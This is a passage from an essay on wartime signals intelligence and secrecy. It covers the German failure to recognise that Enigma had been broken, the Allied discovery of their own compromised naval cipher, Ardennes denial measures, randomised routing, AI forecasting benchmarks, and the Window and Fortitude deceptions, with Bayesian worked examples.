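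The Army Security Agency mainly criticizes the German studies for being theoretical and never using real messages. The investigators therefore did not see how often routine reports and careless repetition gave the enemy cribs. They began with a very low estimate of the chance of a break, which made them hard to persuade. If the navy in the first example had put the chance at 0.1% instead of 5%, twelve missed convoys would have raised its estimate only to 1.6%, even with no radar to explain the misses.

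### The Polish evidence

The Germans had direct evidence that should have raised their estimate of the chance that Enigma had been broken. Polish mathematicians had been reading Enigma for several years before the war. Meyer describes how, in late 1939, German investigators captured Polish papers that included decrypts of German messages. Prisoners confirmed that Poland had broken the machine but could not explain how, because only a small group knew the method and the mathematicians had escaped.

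The German investigators re-examined Enigma and found a weakness in the way operators sent the starting position for each message. They doubted that the Poles had exploited it, because that would have required either a special machine, which the Poles had in fact built, or a long punched-card operation. In 1940 the Germans changed the procedure and increased the number of plugboard cables from six to ten, then ended the inquiry.

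The mistake was to treat a past weakness, once corrected, as irrelevant to present security. If a few young mathematicians had broken a cipher machine that German experts thought safe, the experts' opinion of the improved machine deserved less trust too.

Few people had the chance to draw this conclusion. The captured papers went to an army officer named Kempe, who was on bad terms with Wilhelm Fenner, the head of codebreaking at the armed forces' cipher department. Kempe told Fenner that the papers showed a cipher had been broken, but never let him see them. Even after the war, Fenner would not accept this as fact. Meyer thinks the navy, which had the most to lose, probably never heard of the Polish decrypts.

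Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, count six major German cipher organisations that cooperated little with each other. Some of Germany's best mathematicians worked in these organisations, so they do not blame a lack of talent. Even within the army's office, no one knew all the work already done on Enigma, according to a May 1943 entry in the war diary.

### The warning of August 1943

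In 1943 the German navy reviewed its U-boats' meetings at sea and found that Allied forces had turned up at every one between 3 and 11 August, a marked change from the weeks before. Meyer reports that the investigators considered a broken cipher, but only as a tentative explanation.

A spy's report dated 10 August, reproduced in *Naval Enigma compromise* (2014), had arrived through Switzerland in the same period. It said that the Allies had been decoding U-boat orders for several months and were reading all of them. It named the source as a Swiss-American secretary in a high position in the US Navy Department. The German navy's security staff replied that continuous reading was out of the question, though the enemy might have recovered cipher papers from a sunken U-boat.

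The two pieces of evidence were much stronger together. A spy might be lying or repeating gossip, but this spy's claim explained why Allied forces kept appearing at the meetings. Radar could help an aircraft find a nearby U-boat, but it could hardly have guided the aircraft to the right empty part of the ocean at the right time.

In keeping with its own theory, the navy sent the U-boats a codeword, "Andromeda", which told them to open a sealed envelope and use the word inside to alter their Enigma settings. This would have helped if the enemy had captured a list of settings, but it did little against an enemy who could find them without one. Even with a captured list, Bletchley's analysts thought such a change merely tiresome, because it left them only 8 possible rotor orders and 26 versions of the plugboard to try.

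Meyer says Fenner's department, which handled ciphers for the armed forces, never heard about the spy's report because a 1940 order from Hitler restricted who could receive secret information. That department knew of the Polish success, while the navy had the spy's warning but not the Polish decrypts.

As late as 1970, Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, argued that if the Allies had been reading Enigma, his service would have seen signs of it in Allied messages. Ratcliff quotes this as typical of Bonatz's colleagues. The argument would be sound only if the Allies had discussed Ultra in ciphers that the Germans could read. They used stronger ones, so his service would have found no signs whether or not the Allies were reading Enigma.

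### How the Allies found their own leak

The Allies had the same problem. In October 1941 they introduced Naval Cipher 3 for messages about Atlantic convoys. *Wartime Achievement on Major British Systems*, an American intelligence study, reports that the Germans read almost all of these messages in February and March 1942, and about 80% from June to mid-December. The Germans had some further success in the first half of 1943.

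The US Navy discovered that Germany was reading Allied naval ciphers by decrypting German Enigma messages. *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, part of a US Navy history, describes the investigation by the Navy's Atlantic Section, which worked on U-boat messages. On the night of 18 February 1943, U-boat headquarters suddenly stopped waiting for one convoy and moved three groups of boats to catch another, which had just received orders to change course. Eight days later, the section reported that it suspected a compromise, but it could not prove it.

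In May the section found proof that the Germans were reading Naval Cipher 3. German headquarters had told two groups of U-boats where convoy HX 237 was at a particular minute on the evening of 6 May, and that its speed was 9.3 knots. The section found a message in the Allies' convoy files that an escort ship had sent in Naval Cipher 3. It gave the convoy's position at the same minute, less than two nautical miles from the German one, and a speed of 9.5 knots. The positions differed slightly because German positions referred to the middle of a grid square.

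Radar and sightings could explain why U-boats were near a convoy, but they could hardly explain such an exact match with the contents of a message. Suppose such a match would turn up half the time if the Germans were reading the cipher, and once in 500 times otherwise. A 5% suspicion would then rise to 93% after one match.

The Allies replaced the cipher on 10 June, about a month after the telltale messages. The British had proposed changing the existing cipher's tables more often until a new code book was ready, but further signs that the Germans were reading it made both navies unwilling to wait.

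The delay before May is harder to excuse. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, another part of the US Navy history, gives several reasons for it. The Germans enciphered their most revealing messages twice with Enigma, so the Americans had trouble reading them. The Atlantic Section did not receive the convoy messages it needed for comparison. British and American communications were so tangled that nobody seemed to know how often a given message had been sent, or in which ciphers. Officials were also reluctant to order an expensive change without certain proof.

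Accounts differ on when the British knew. The Independent's *Revealed* says Bletchley had discovered the leak by November 1942, seven months before the change. The Naval History and Heritage Command says the British had no idea and changed the cipher at American urging. But the wartime history records that the British had found cases before May 1943, though nobody had acted on them. The Allies were therefore slow too, but they were luckier than the Germans because they could read the enemy messages in which the proof appeared.

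A second alarm shows how easily investigators can blame the wrong channel. In September 1943 U-boats again seemed to expect particular convoys, and the Americans suspected the new cipher. The British replied that the Germans could have learned the general pattern of sailings from minor codes. In October and November the Americans found German messages that matched dispatches in the new cipher, and the British accepted the October case.

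The German records, however, suggest that the Germans never read the new cipher. They could plausibly have got their information from Allied broadcasts to merchant ships, whose code they could read. In the November case, the Germans knew the new route for ships that had lost their convoy, which the Allies had broadcast to merchant ships, but apparently not the convoy's own route. In the October case, the escort had also asked for the position to be broadcast to merchant ships.

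### Testing a channel

The simplest way for a navy that cannot read the enemy's messages to test whether its own cipher is broken is to send a false message in it and see whether the enemy reacts. American codebreakers used a false message before Midway to identify a place name. Dönitz could have ordered two imaginary U-boats to meet in an empty part of the ocean and had an aircraft watch from a distance. Meyer's history mentions no such test.

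Suppose an enemy aircraft would visit the chosen place 2% of the time by chance, and 40% of the time if the enemy were reading the order. One visit would raise the estimated probability of a leak from 5% to 51%. No visit would lower it only to about 3%, because a careful enemy often leaves intelligence unused. The test is much better at revealing a leak than at ruling one out. It also fails if the enemy can tell that the order is false, perhaps because no real U-boat signals from the area.

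A navy can compare what happens to real orders sent in different ways, without inventing any. Suppose it picks ten of twenty meetings at random and arranges them by radio, and arranges the other ten in sealed orders before the boats sail. The enemy turns up at seven of the first ten and one of the second. If the method of sending made no difference, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur only about 1% of the time. Better radar cannot explain the gap, because it would help the enemy equally in both groups. The boats in both groups should transmit equally often, or direction finding may cause the difference instead.

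The same method can distinguish a broken cipher from a spy at headquarters. Staff would know about only some of the meetings arranged in sealed orders. If the enemy appears only at those, there is probably a spy. The method cannot distinguish a broken cipher from stolen keys, such as those John Walker sold to the Soviet Union, but in either case the navy should stop trusting its radio messages.

Both experiments use the enemy's behaviour as evidence, but an independent review can find a weakness before the enemy has done anything visible. The German navy's communications service judged the security of the ciphers it was responsible for, so it would have had to admit its own failure if it found them insecure. When the army's cipher office studied naval procedures in May 1944, it found the emergency key completely inadequate and concluded that the normal one was probably solvable too.

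Besides independence, reviewers need real intercepted messages, time, access to other departments' files, and permission to assume that the enemy has better machines than they do. The Atlantic Section lacked access to other departments' files until May 1943.

### When the enemy has broken nothing

An opponent with good AI might work out a plan from satellite photographs, shipping data, fuel purchases and the habits of commanders, without reading any secret message. The dispute of September 1943 is a rough precedent, because the U-boats were waiting across a route that most convoys of that type had used since July. A competent analyst could have chosen the same position from past sailings alone.

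This kind of inference would make broken ciphers harder to detect. If AI had a 30% chance of causing twelve missed convoys, suspicion of the cipher would be only 8%, as with radar in the first example. A navy might then blame its opponent's software for years while the opponent was reading its messages.

A false message sent in the cipher would still test whether the opponent was reading the cipher. It would not show whether the opponent was inferring the navy's plans from other evidence, because an opponent relying on inference would never see the message. To test for inference, the navy would have to plant false traces, such as fuel orders for a voyage that will not happen. This is more expensive and less conclusive, since a system that combines many sources may give little weight to one false trace. Investigators also could not expect a match like the one that revealed that Naval Cipher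 3 had been broken, because a forecast based on patterns would not normally reproduce the exact figures in a secret dispatch.

Comparing outcomes would still work if the navy varied the traces instead of the means of sending orders. It could choose by lot which convoys follow the usual timetable, then check whether the enemy anticipates those more often. If the enemy anticipates convoys equally often whether their orders are sent by radio or sealed, but anticipates those on unusual timetables less often, it is probably learning from the navy's habits. But small differences take a long time to detect. The navy would need about 110 convoys to have a four-in-five chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, a rise from 25% to 50% in how often the enemy is waiting. Few campaigns offer that many comparable operations, and the opponent's software may change before the test is finished.

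Independent review is the most promising of these methods against inference, because it does not require detecting what the enemy is doing. A commander could give a separate team the best available AI and only the information an opponent could collect, then ask it to forecast the next operation. If the team does much better than chance over many operations, an opponent probably could too. Failure to beat chance is weaker evidence that the plans are safe, because the opponent may have better software or data that the team overlooked. The German navy underestimated its opponents in this way when it imagined a machine that could solve Enigma but did not think it worth building.

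## Withholding information and acting at random

A navy that suspects its messages or habits are revealing information to the enemy can use denial, which means withholding true information from an opponent. Denial nearly always keeps information from some of the navy's own people too, which makes the force slower and harder to coordinate.

### Forms of denial

Enciphering hides the content of messages while letting a force keep using its radios. Clerks must spend time enciphering and deciphering, and every unit needs the current keys. An enemy who can't read the messages can still take bearings on the transmitters and study who calls whom and how often, which codebreakers call traffic analysis. A new cipher can immediately stop the enemy from reading messages, as the German navy's 1942 change to its Enigma machines did, but a force seldom knows when the enemy has broken its current one.

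Radio silence defeats codebreakers, direction finders and traffic analysts alike. Commanders must then send orders by courier or by landline, a telephone or telegraph cable that the enemy can seldom tap. A courier may need hours for an exchange that takes minutes by radio, and a unit in trouble can't radio for help. Landlines are quick, but an advancing army leaves them behind.

Dispersal hides the size of a force. An analyst learns very little from a photograph of ten trucks in a village, even if there are ten trucks in each of a hundred other villages. Dispersal also makes the trucks harder to assemble, because they have to reach one place in the right order, on roads that other units are also using.

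Compartments limit each person's knowledge to what their own task requires. If everyone who knows a plan has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, ten people will keep the secret about nine times in ten, but 300 people will keep it only about one time in twenty. But people left out of the plan cannot prepare for their part in it or point out its mistakes.

Delaying a decision protects it from every source of intelligence, because nobody can discover a choice before it is made. In the example of the river with two bridges, if the enemy chooses its bridge at midnight, a courier's bag captured that evening is no use to the general. But the enemy must then either have troops and ammunition ready for both attacks or attack with whatever it can move before dawn.

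### How Germany hid the Ardennes offensive

By the autumn of 1944 the Allies had driven the German army in the west back to Germany's border. On 16 December the Germans surprised them with a large offensive through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills in Belgium and Luxembourg. Most of the attack fell on an American corps whose three infantry divisions held about 85 miles of front, roughly three times the normal distance.

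Sons of Liberty Museum's *Ardennes, Battle of the Bulge*, a copy of a chapter from the US Army's official history, describes how the Germans kept their plan secret. Hitler personally chose who could know it. At each of the two headquarters in charge, those chosen were the commander, the chief of staff, the operations and quartermaster officers and one aide. They signed statements accepting the death penalty for any breach of secrecy, and at the higher headquarters they kept a separate war diary without a secretary. Liaison officers carried messages between headquarters but could not travel by air, because in 1940 an aircraft carrying Germany's plan of attack had come down in Belgium.

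The troops gathered in the Eifel, the hills on the German side of the border. They moved only at night and hid in woods and small villages. Units not already facing the enemy kept off the radio. Germany also spread a false story to explain the build-up, claiming that it was collecting a reserve further north to defend the Rhine.

In EUCMH's *Hasso Manteuffel* (2022), the general who commanded one of the attacking tank armies lists how secrecy hindered him. His intelligence officer and his artillery, engineer and signals commanders knew nothing at first. Division commanders learned of the plan in early December, and the troops only on the evening before the attack. Officers had to carry orders by hand because Manteuffel's army could not mention the offensive by radio or telephone.

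The attackers stopped patrolling around 1 December, in case the Americans captured someone who would talk, and so knew less about the positions in front of them. Engineers could not properly examine the river Our, which the army had to cross and which high water was changing daily. During the final two nights, some gun crews did not find their positions and some artillery observers did not find their batteries.

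The most serious difficulty was supply. The army stored fuel and ammunition along the Rhine or east of it so that the build-up would look defensive, and the quartermasters received their orders too late to plan how to bring the stores forward. Manteuffel thought this would have done no harm if the army had had enough vehicles and fuel. But it was short of both, and from 22 December even single vehicles could hardly use the roads by day. He still thought surprise was worth the trouble. His account makes it hard to say how much the secrecy hurt the offensive, because a better-equipped army could have kept the same secrets with less disruption to its supplies.

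### What Ultra still showed

The silence worked well against the codebreakers who read the German army's messages. *Records and Memory* (2025), by a former GCHQ historian, quotes a 1945 history by Bletchley's traffic analysts. The army transmitted so little in November 1944 that Bletchley broke its main Enigma key in the west only three times, and the army's messages gave no sign of an offensive.

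Other ciphers were more revealing. *A Historic Failure in the Social Domain* (Van Doren, 2005) lists 29 decrypts or groups of decrypts from 18 September to 15 December about preparations for the offensive. Railway messages showed that tank units were moving to the west bank of the Rhine. The German air force was assembling fighters in the west, and its reconnaissance aircraft were studying crossings of the Meuse, a river well behind the American lines. The Japanese ambassador in Berlin, whose reports the Americans could read, told Tokyo in September that Hitler intended to launch a large offensive in the west at the beginning of November. In mid-November, Germany's foreign minister told the ambassador that the intention had not changed.

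The Allies therefore knew that Germany had built up a strong reserve of tanks, but not where it would attack. Most of their intelligence staffs expected a counterattack further north once American troops crossed the river Roer, which was what Germany wanted them to think.

Van Doren's list makes the warning look clearer than it was at the time. Allied commands received an average of 40 to 50 decrypts a day about the western front between October and January. At that rate, the 29 items were scattered among about 4,000.

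But Ultra was not the only source. In *The Ardennes Campaign*, a 1980 talk to NSA analysts, Pogue recalled studying the failure as an official historian just after the war. His assistant collected the intelligence reports of every American unit from 1 September to the day of the attack. Prisoners, patrols, spies and aircraft had given a surprisingly good picture of the build-up, but the staffs had found an innocent explanation for each part of it. They thought new German units were in the Ardennes to get used to the front in a quiet sector, as new American units were. They took strict orders to save petrol as a sign that the German army was running out, when it was saving petrol for the attack.

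Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery's intelligence officer came close to predicting the German attack. He wrote that the Allies could expect a surprise before Christmas if Hitler were running the war, but that the cautious Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt was now in charge. In fact Hitler was running it, and Rundstedt had argued for a smaller attack.

### When a good source goes quiet

Pogue thought the main reason for these mistakes was that the staffs had become used to Ultra and assumed it would warn them of any attack. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American army group in the sector, later said much the same. He added that it had apparently not occurred to his intelligence staff that Germany could prepare an offensive in complete radio silence.

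Van Doren disputes this. On 17 November Bradley's own staff had reported that the Germans could gather two divisions and up to fifty tanks near the front without any Allied source noticing, as they had just done in the Netherlands. Van Doren thinks Bradley was too absorbed in his rivalry with Montgomery to weigh the evidence. The two explanations are compatible, since the staff could have been reassured by a quiet December even after writing a sound warning in November.

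The Allies had also dealt with such silence before. Hinsley notes that German forces in France used landlines until the end of 1943, so Ultra revealed little about them. The Allies planned the invasion with the help of agents, resistance groups and aerial photographs, and did not take the silence to mean that German troops were absent.

Silence from an intelligence source should be more reassuring the more likely the source was to give a warning. Suppose a military staff puts the chance of an offensive at 20% and expects Ultra to reveal nine offensives in ten. A month without a warning should then lower its estimate to about 2%. If the enemy has stopped using its radios, and Ultra would now reveal only one offensive in ten, a month without a warning should lower the estimate to about 18%.

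An unusual silence can be a warning. If armies go quiet before 80% of offensives but in only 20% of other months, silence should raise an estimated 20% chance of an offensive to 50%. Bletchley's traffic analysts had some evidence of this kind, because in October and November they had linked radio silences to German formations moving to new positions.

One of these analysts, Neil Webster, wrote forty years later that in December he and a colleague had read a message that set up a radio network for the German armoured divisions and ordered them to keep almost completely silent on it. He wanted to tell Bletchley's intelligence section that this looked like preparation for an offensive. His unit met and decided against it because they would look silly if they were wrong. Webster later heard that the intelligence section had already suspected an attack but had left such conclusions to the headquarters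 of General Eisenhower, the Allied commander in the west.

*Records and Memory* warns against relying too much on one man's recollection, but agrees that compartmentalizing work did harm at Bletchley, because analysts often did not understand the meaning of work done earlier in the chain. The 1945 history recommended telling intelligence staffs about gaps in the enemy's radio traffic and in Bletchley's ability to read it. Bradley's staff could have benefited from knowing that Bletchley had broken the main army key only three times in a month.

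### Choosing by lot

The denial measures in the Ardennes protected an existing plan. A side can also make its plan impossible to predict by choosing it at random, which is called randomisation.

The convoy with five equally good routes is a simple case. If its commander draws one by lot, the submarines will meet it one time in five however they choose their own route. If the convoy loses ten ships in each meeting, its expected loss is two ships. Records of every past voyage, a psychological profile of the commander and unlimited computing power would not help the submarines, because the draw is unrelated to any of them. The convoy cannot do better against a good opponent, because submarines that also draw their route by lot will meet it one time in five whatever it does.

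Real routes are rarely equally safe. Suppose aircraft can protect one of them, so that a convoy caught there loses five ships instead of ten. The convoy should use that route twice as often as each of the others, with a probability of 1/3 for the protected route and 1/6 for each of the rest. The expected loss is then about 1.7 ships whichever route the submarines choose (5 × 1/3 or 10 × 1/6), so they gain nothing by preferring one. Submarines that always wait on the protected route will find the convoy a third of the time, but they will sink fewer ships when they do.

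Suppose one route is better whether or not the submarines are there. The convoy loses ten ships if it meets the submarines on any route, but storms on the four longer routes also sink an average of one ship per voyage. The convoy should still give each route a 1/5 chance, because if it used the direct route more often, the submarines would wait there. It then loses an average of two ships to submarines and 0.8 to storms, a total of 2.8.

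Being unpredictable loses the convoy an average of 0.8 ships to storms. If it always took the direct route, it would avoid the storms but lose ten ships whenever the submarines were waiting there. Drawing lots is therefore better if the chance that they are waiting there is above 28%. If the convoy would lose more than ten ships to storms on each of the longer routes, it should always go direct, even if the enemy knows it will.

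### A general with a coin

Fearon, whose theory of war depends on states' private information, applied this idea to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He uses artificial general intelligence, or AGI, broadly, for both current AI and systems far more capable than people. Suppose a general chooses between several lines of attack by flipping coins in a private room. A powerful enough machine could in principle calculate how a coin will land from the way it leaves the thumb, but it could not get the measurements it would need. Fearon concludes that no AI could anticipate the attack, at least until the order goes out.

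Randomisation protects a plan from inference, but the enemy may still intercept the order once the commander sends it, so the order needs ciphers, couriers or sealed envelopes to protect it. In 1942, for example, German codebreakers were reading Naval Cipher 3, and a convoy route drawn by lot would have been no safer if the commander had then sent it in that cipher.

An intercepted order is more useful to an enemy who can respond quickly. The general at the river needed a whole night to march troops between the bridges. If the attacker chose a bridge by flipping a coin at midnight and sent the order at once, the general could read it and the attacker would still find the bridge undefended half the time. Better AI could shorten the time it takes to intercept and understand an order, but it would not make the troops march faster.

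### How well AI forecasts events

A side that does not randomise its actions must rely on its opponent being a poor forecaster, and AI systems have recently become good forecasters. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. Some of its questions come from regularly updated data, including share prices and counts of armed clashes. Others come from prediction websites and more often concern one-off events.

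In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. A system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from prediction websites.

The gap had closed quickly. Earlier in 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters had an error score of about 0.039 on those questions, compared with 0.059 for the best AI. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who gave an 80% chance to every event that then happened would score about 0.04, and one who gave 76% would score about 0.058.

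Other evidence is less favourable to AI. The human forecasts in ForecastBench date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how superforecasters would have done on the newer questions. Professional forecasters still did better than AI in a tournament with 173 AI systems and 297 questions that the forecasting website Metaculus ran from January to April 2026.

Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result, also objects to the questions. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that one of the supposedly harder questions asked whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a report that surveyed forecasters, many of whom thought AI still struggled with political judgement where data is sparse.

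An enemy's military plans are harder to forecast than anything in these tests. A test question states exactly what to predict, and people rarely choose the outcome to prove the forecaster wrong. In December 1944 the Allied staffs spent most of their effort predicting when the German reserve would counterattack on the Roer, and a better prediction would not have warned them of the offensive in the Ardennes.

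But an opponent's forecasts can be dangerous without being very good. The agent in the port was right only 60% of the time. If the commander had regular habits, AI could do the convoy as much harm as that agent without understanding how the commander thought.

### What no forecaster can know

Fearon argues that some events will remain unpredictable even if nobody flips a coin. Whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028 depends on a huge number of small interactions, many of them invisible, and the number grows rapidly as a forecaster looks further ahead. He compares the problem to predicting next week's lottery numbers, or whether it will rain in Beijing on a particular day many months away.

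An AI system could still give probabilities. Fearon objects that no real test data exist for a unique military event, such as an attempt to destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons at once. The system's owner would have to rely on simulations full of assumptions and could hardly tell whether the forecasts were good or badly misleading. This argument is strong for rare events but weak for convoy routes or daily patrols, because an opponent can check its forecasts of those every week.

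Fearon also cites a 2025 working paper by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, which considers the limits that physics and computational complexity place on computers. Complexity theory studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. If each of 50 missile launchers could be in either of two valleys, there are about a quadrillion possible arrangements, and ten more launchers would multiply that by about a thousand. For some problems, no known method avoids this kind of growth in the work required.

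Such limits usually apply to finding an exact answer in the hardest cases. Chess has far too many possible games for any computer to examine them all, yet computers easily beat the best human players with approximate methods. Similarly, a submarine commander only needs to do better than one in five. The coin gives firmer protection because the information the enemy wants does not exist until the general flips it, so there is nothing to calculate.

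### Why randomising is difficult in practice

People who try to act randomly without a device usually do it badly, typically by switching too often. A commander who never uses the same route twice in a row leaves only four possibilities, which raises the enemy's chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%. Average losses are then half a ship per voyage higher than with random choice. Avoiding the last two routes raises the enemy's chance to 33%, and average losses are 1.3 ships higher than with random choice. An opponent with good software would notice either habit after enough voyages.

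The commander can solve this problem with an ordinary die by numbering the routes from one to five and rolling again after a six. Accepting the result is harder, because few officers would want to explain after a disaster on the northern route that they had sent the next convoy the same way because of a die roll. But if the staff can ask for another roll whenever the result looks foolish, the enemy can rule out routes by working out which ones the staff would think foolish. Even the participants in the Strasbourg experiment, who had little to lose, could not fully ignore what they knew.

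A more basic difficulty with acting at random is that preparations commit a force before it acts. Before the Ardennes offensive, German railways moved the equivalent of 66 divisions. Hitler could not have chosen at random between the Ardennes and another sector on 15 December, the day before the attack, because the troops, guns and bridging equipment were already in the Eifel. To keep a real choice open until then, he would have needed a second force in another sector, and he barely had enough for one. He could have chosen at random in October, but the Allies would then have had two months to notice the preparations.

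Suppose each day of preparation for an attack has a 10% chance of revealing its location to the enemy. If preparations take ten days after a coin flip decides the location, the location has a 35% chance of staying secret. If they take two days, it has an 81% chance. If better surveillance raises the daily chance of discovery to 30%, these figures fall to 3% and 49%.

Randomisation therefore works best for forces whose preparations look the same whatever they are going to do. A convoy loads the same fuel in the same port for any of its five routes, and its commander can learn which one to take from a sealed envelope opened at sea. Bombers that can reach several targets from one airfield are in a similar position. An army that must build up stores behind one part of the front before it attacks depends much more on hiding them.

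## Decoys, false signals and poisoned data

An army that cannot hide its preparations can still mislead the enemy about what they mean. Deception (feeding an opponent false or confusing information) usually needs some denial (hiding true information), because a false story about an attack is useless if the enemy can see the real attack.

### Confusing an opponent or convincing it

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) distinguishes deception that increases ambiguity, so that the opponent does not know what to believe, from deception that reduces ambiguity by making a single wrong answer look convincing. A US Army manual still used the distinction when the Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported on it.

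The two kinds carry different risks. At the river with two bridges, suppose the attack will come in the north and the general's scouts are starting to notice. The attackers could light fires and run engines at both bridges. The general would have to guess, and would stop the attack half the time. Or they could plant a false order naming the south bridge. A general who believes the order will march south and miss the attack, but one who recognizes it as false will know to defend the north. Planting the order is therefore better than causing confusion only if the general is more likely than not to believe it.

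Germany used deception of the convincing kind before attacking the Soviet Union in June 1941. It could not hide the troops massing on the border, so it presented the build-up as an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain. It also encouraged rumours, which it had apparently not started, that Hitler would issue an ultimatum before any attack, and Stalin waited for an ultimatum that never came.

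Most opponents hedge more than Stalin did, so a deception meant to convince them may only confuse them, which can still be useful. In 1944 the Allies invented threats to Norway, the Balkans and several other places. The Germans did not believe all of them, but they kept troops in Norway and the Balkans when they needed them in France.

Daniel and Herbig think a deception should count as successful only if the opponent acts on the false belief and the deceiver gains from the action. They also cite a survey of ten windfalls, cases in which one side seemed to obtain the other's secrets by luck. The recipients believed all five that were plants and dismissed four of the five genuine ones as too good to be true. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that when an opponent is alert to deception, most of the information it rejects may be genuine.

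### Window over Hamburg

In July 1943 the British used strips of metal foil, code-named Window, to confuse German radar. Radar sends out radio pulses and detects their echoes. A strip half as long as the radio waves gives a very strong echo for its size, because the waves make the electric current in it resonate, and the strip re-transmits the signal. The German Würzburg radar, which directed anti-aircraft guns, searchlights and night fighters, used a wavelength of 53.5 cm, so the British cut strips about 27 cm long. The night fighters' own radar used 61 cm, which was close enough for the same strips to disrupt it.

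Britain and Germany had both known for some time that foil could disrupt radar, but RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* explains that each held back from using it for fear that the other would copy it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah*, the Royal Air Force (RAF) waited for more than a year. O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* says that the British used the time to find ways to limit the effect of foil on their own radar, and Churchill then approved its use. It also says that Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, was so alarmed by German trials in 1942 that he banned further experiments, including work on countermeasures, in case the secret leaked. The ban left German radar operators unprepared for a technique the British already knew.

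On the night of 24 July, bombers raiding Hamburg dropped 92 million strips of foil, which produced as many radar echoes as a force of 11,000 aircraft. Searchlights waved aimlessly, and ground controllers could not direct their fighters. HISTORY.com's *Operation Gomorrah is launched* reports that Britain lost 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5%. A raid on Hamburg in similar weather a year earlier had lost 7.2% of its aircraft. The Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")* quotes the historian Alfred Price, who took 6% as the normal loss rate for Hamburg and estimated that the RAF would have lost about fifty aircraft without the foil.

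The Germans recovered quickly. In three more raids on Hamburg over the next ten days, British losses rose to 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1%. Before Window, German controllers had guided individual fighters to individual bombers, which the foil made impossible. But the foil also showed roughly where the bomber stream was. The controllers began to broadcast a running commentary on the stream's position, and the fighters flew into it and looked for bombers by eye. On 17 August the RAF lost 7% of the aircraft it sent to bomb the rocket research station at Peenemünde.

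By early 1944 most German night fighters also had a new radar on a wavelength the strips did not affect, and some could home in on the bombers' own radar transmissions. In January the RAF lost an average of 6.3% of its aircraft on raids over Germany. On 30 March it lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg, its worst night of the war.

Window still had some effect, because the anti-aircraft guns continued to rely on the Würzburg. On 24 March 1944 strong winds scattered the foil, and radar-guided guns shot down 50 of the 72 aircraft the RAF lost, although on most nights fighters did far more damage than guns. The wind also pushed bombers away from the protection of the stream, so the scattered foil was probably only part of the reason the guns shot down so many.

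Window was the kind of deception that confuses the enemy, which helps explain why it kept working after the Germans discovered it. After the first night they knew that most of the echoes were false, but they still could not tell which ones. By contrast, a planted order becomes useless, or even harmful to the side that planted it, once the enemy recognises it. Window's largest benefit, however, came from surprise and lasted only a few weeks.

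### Double-Cross and Fortitude

Britain's best-known wartime deception was meant to convince Germany of falsehoods, and it depended on reading German messages. From 1940 the British caught German spies as they arrived and persuaded many of them to send false reports home under supervision. The Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, a double cross, decided what they would say. According to HistoryNet, its chairman, the Oxford historian John Masterman, slowly realised that there might be no German spies in Britain outside British control. By July 1942 decrypted messages had convinced the British that there were none.

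The decrypts let the committee track false reports after they left Britain. A controlled agent sent a report by radio or letter to a station of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service. The station enciphered the report on the Abwehr's version of Enigma and forwarded it to Berlin. Dilly Knox, a Bletchley codebreaker, had worked out how to read that machine by the end of 1941, and his section later decrypted 140,000 Abwehr messages. The committee could see from these which reports the Abwehr passed on and how far it trusted them, while decrypts of military orders sometimes showed what German forces did next. The false reports also gave the codebreakers cribs, or known text to match against the enciphered messages, because the British had written the reports themselves.

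Decrypts also led the committee to its best agent. In early 1942 Bletchley read puzzling reports to Madrid from an unknown spy who claimed to be in Britain but described nonexistent convoys and Glasgow men who would "do anything for a liter of wine". The spy was Juan Pujol Garcia, a Spaniard in Lisbon who was inventing everything with the help of a tourist guide. The British had already rejected his offer to work for them. Then they read one of his reports of an imaginary convoy to Malta, followed by orders to German units to intercept it. They brought him to England in April, gave him the code name Garbo, and helped him invent about thirty sub-agents.

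In 1943 the Allies tried to make Germany expect an invasion of northern France that September. The deception failed because German intelligence judged, correctly, that the forces in Britain were too small. For the real invasion in 1944 the Allies had 35 to 40 divisions available, so they invented enough others to make the total look about twice as large. English Heritage's *D-Day's Bodyguard* describes the most important invented force, an American army group in south-east England under General George Patton, apparently preparing to cross to the Pas-de-Calais, the nearest part of France. This plan, Fortitude South, was meant to make the Germans treat the Normandy landings as a diversion and hold back their reserves for a second invasion.

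Between January 1944 and the landings on 6 June, Garbo and Madrid exchanged more than 500 radio messages, according to MI5's *Agent GARBO*. Early on 6 June he warned that the invasion was about to begin. The warning came too late to help the defenders, but it strengthened the Germans' trust in him. On 9 June he reported that Normandy was a feint and that the main attack would come at Calais. Germany then recalled an infantry division on its way to Normandy and sent two tank divisions towards Calais. For two weeks it kept seven divisions out of the fighting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South* notes that Field Marshal von Rundstedt cited Garbo's reports by name, and that Ultra confirmed the Germans believed the story.

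It is hard to say how much the reports changed, because German commanders already thought Calais the most likely place for an invasion and might have waited there for some time anyway. Daniel and colleagues place Fortitude South about three-quarters of the way from complete confusion to complete conviction, because German troops continued to guard other parts of the coast. They also quote R. F. Hesketh, one of the officers who carried out the plan. His reference to Aesop's fly, which sat on a chariot's axle and believed it was raising all the dust, suggests that the deceivers may have overestimated their own effect.

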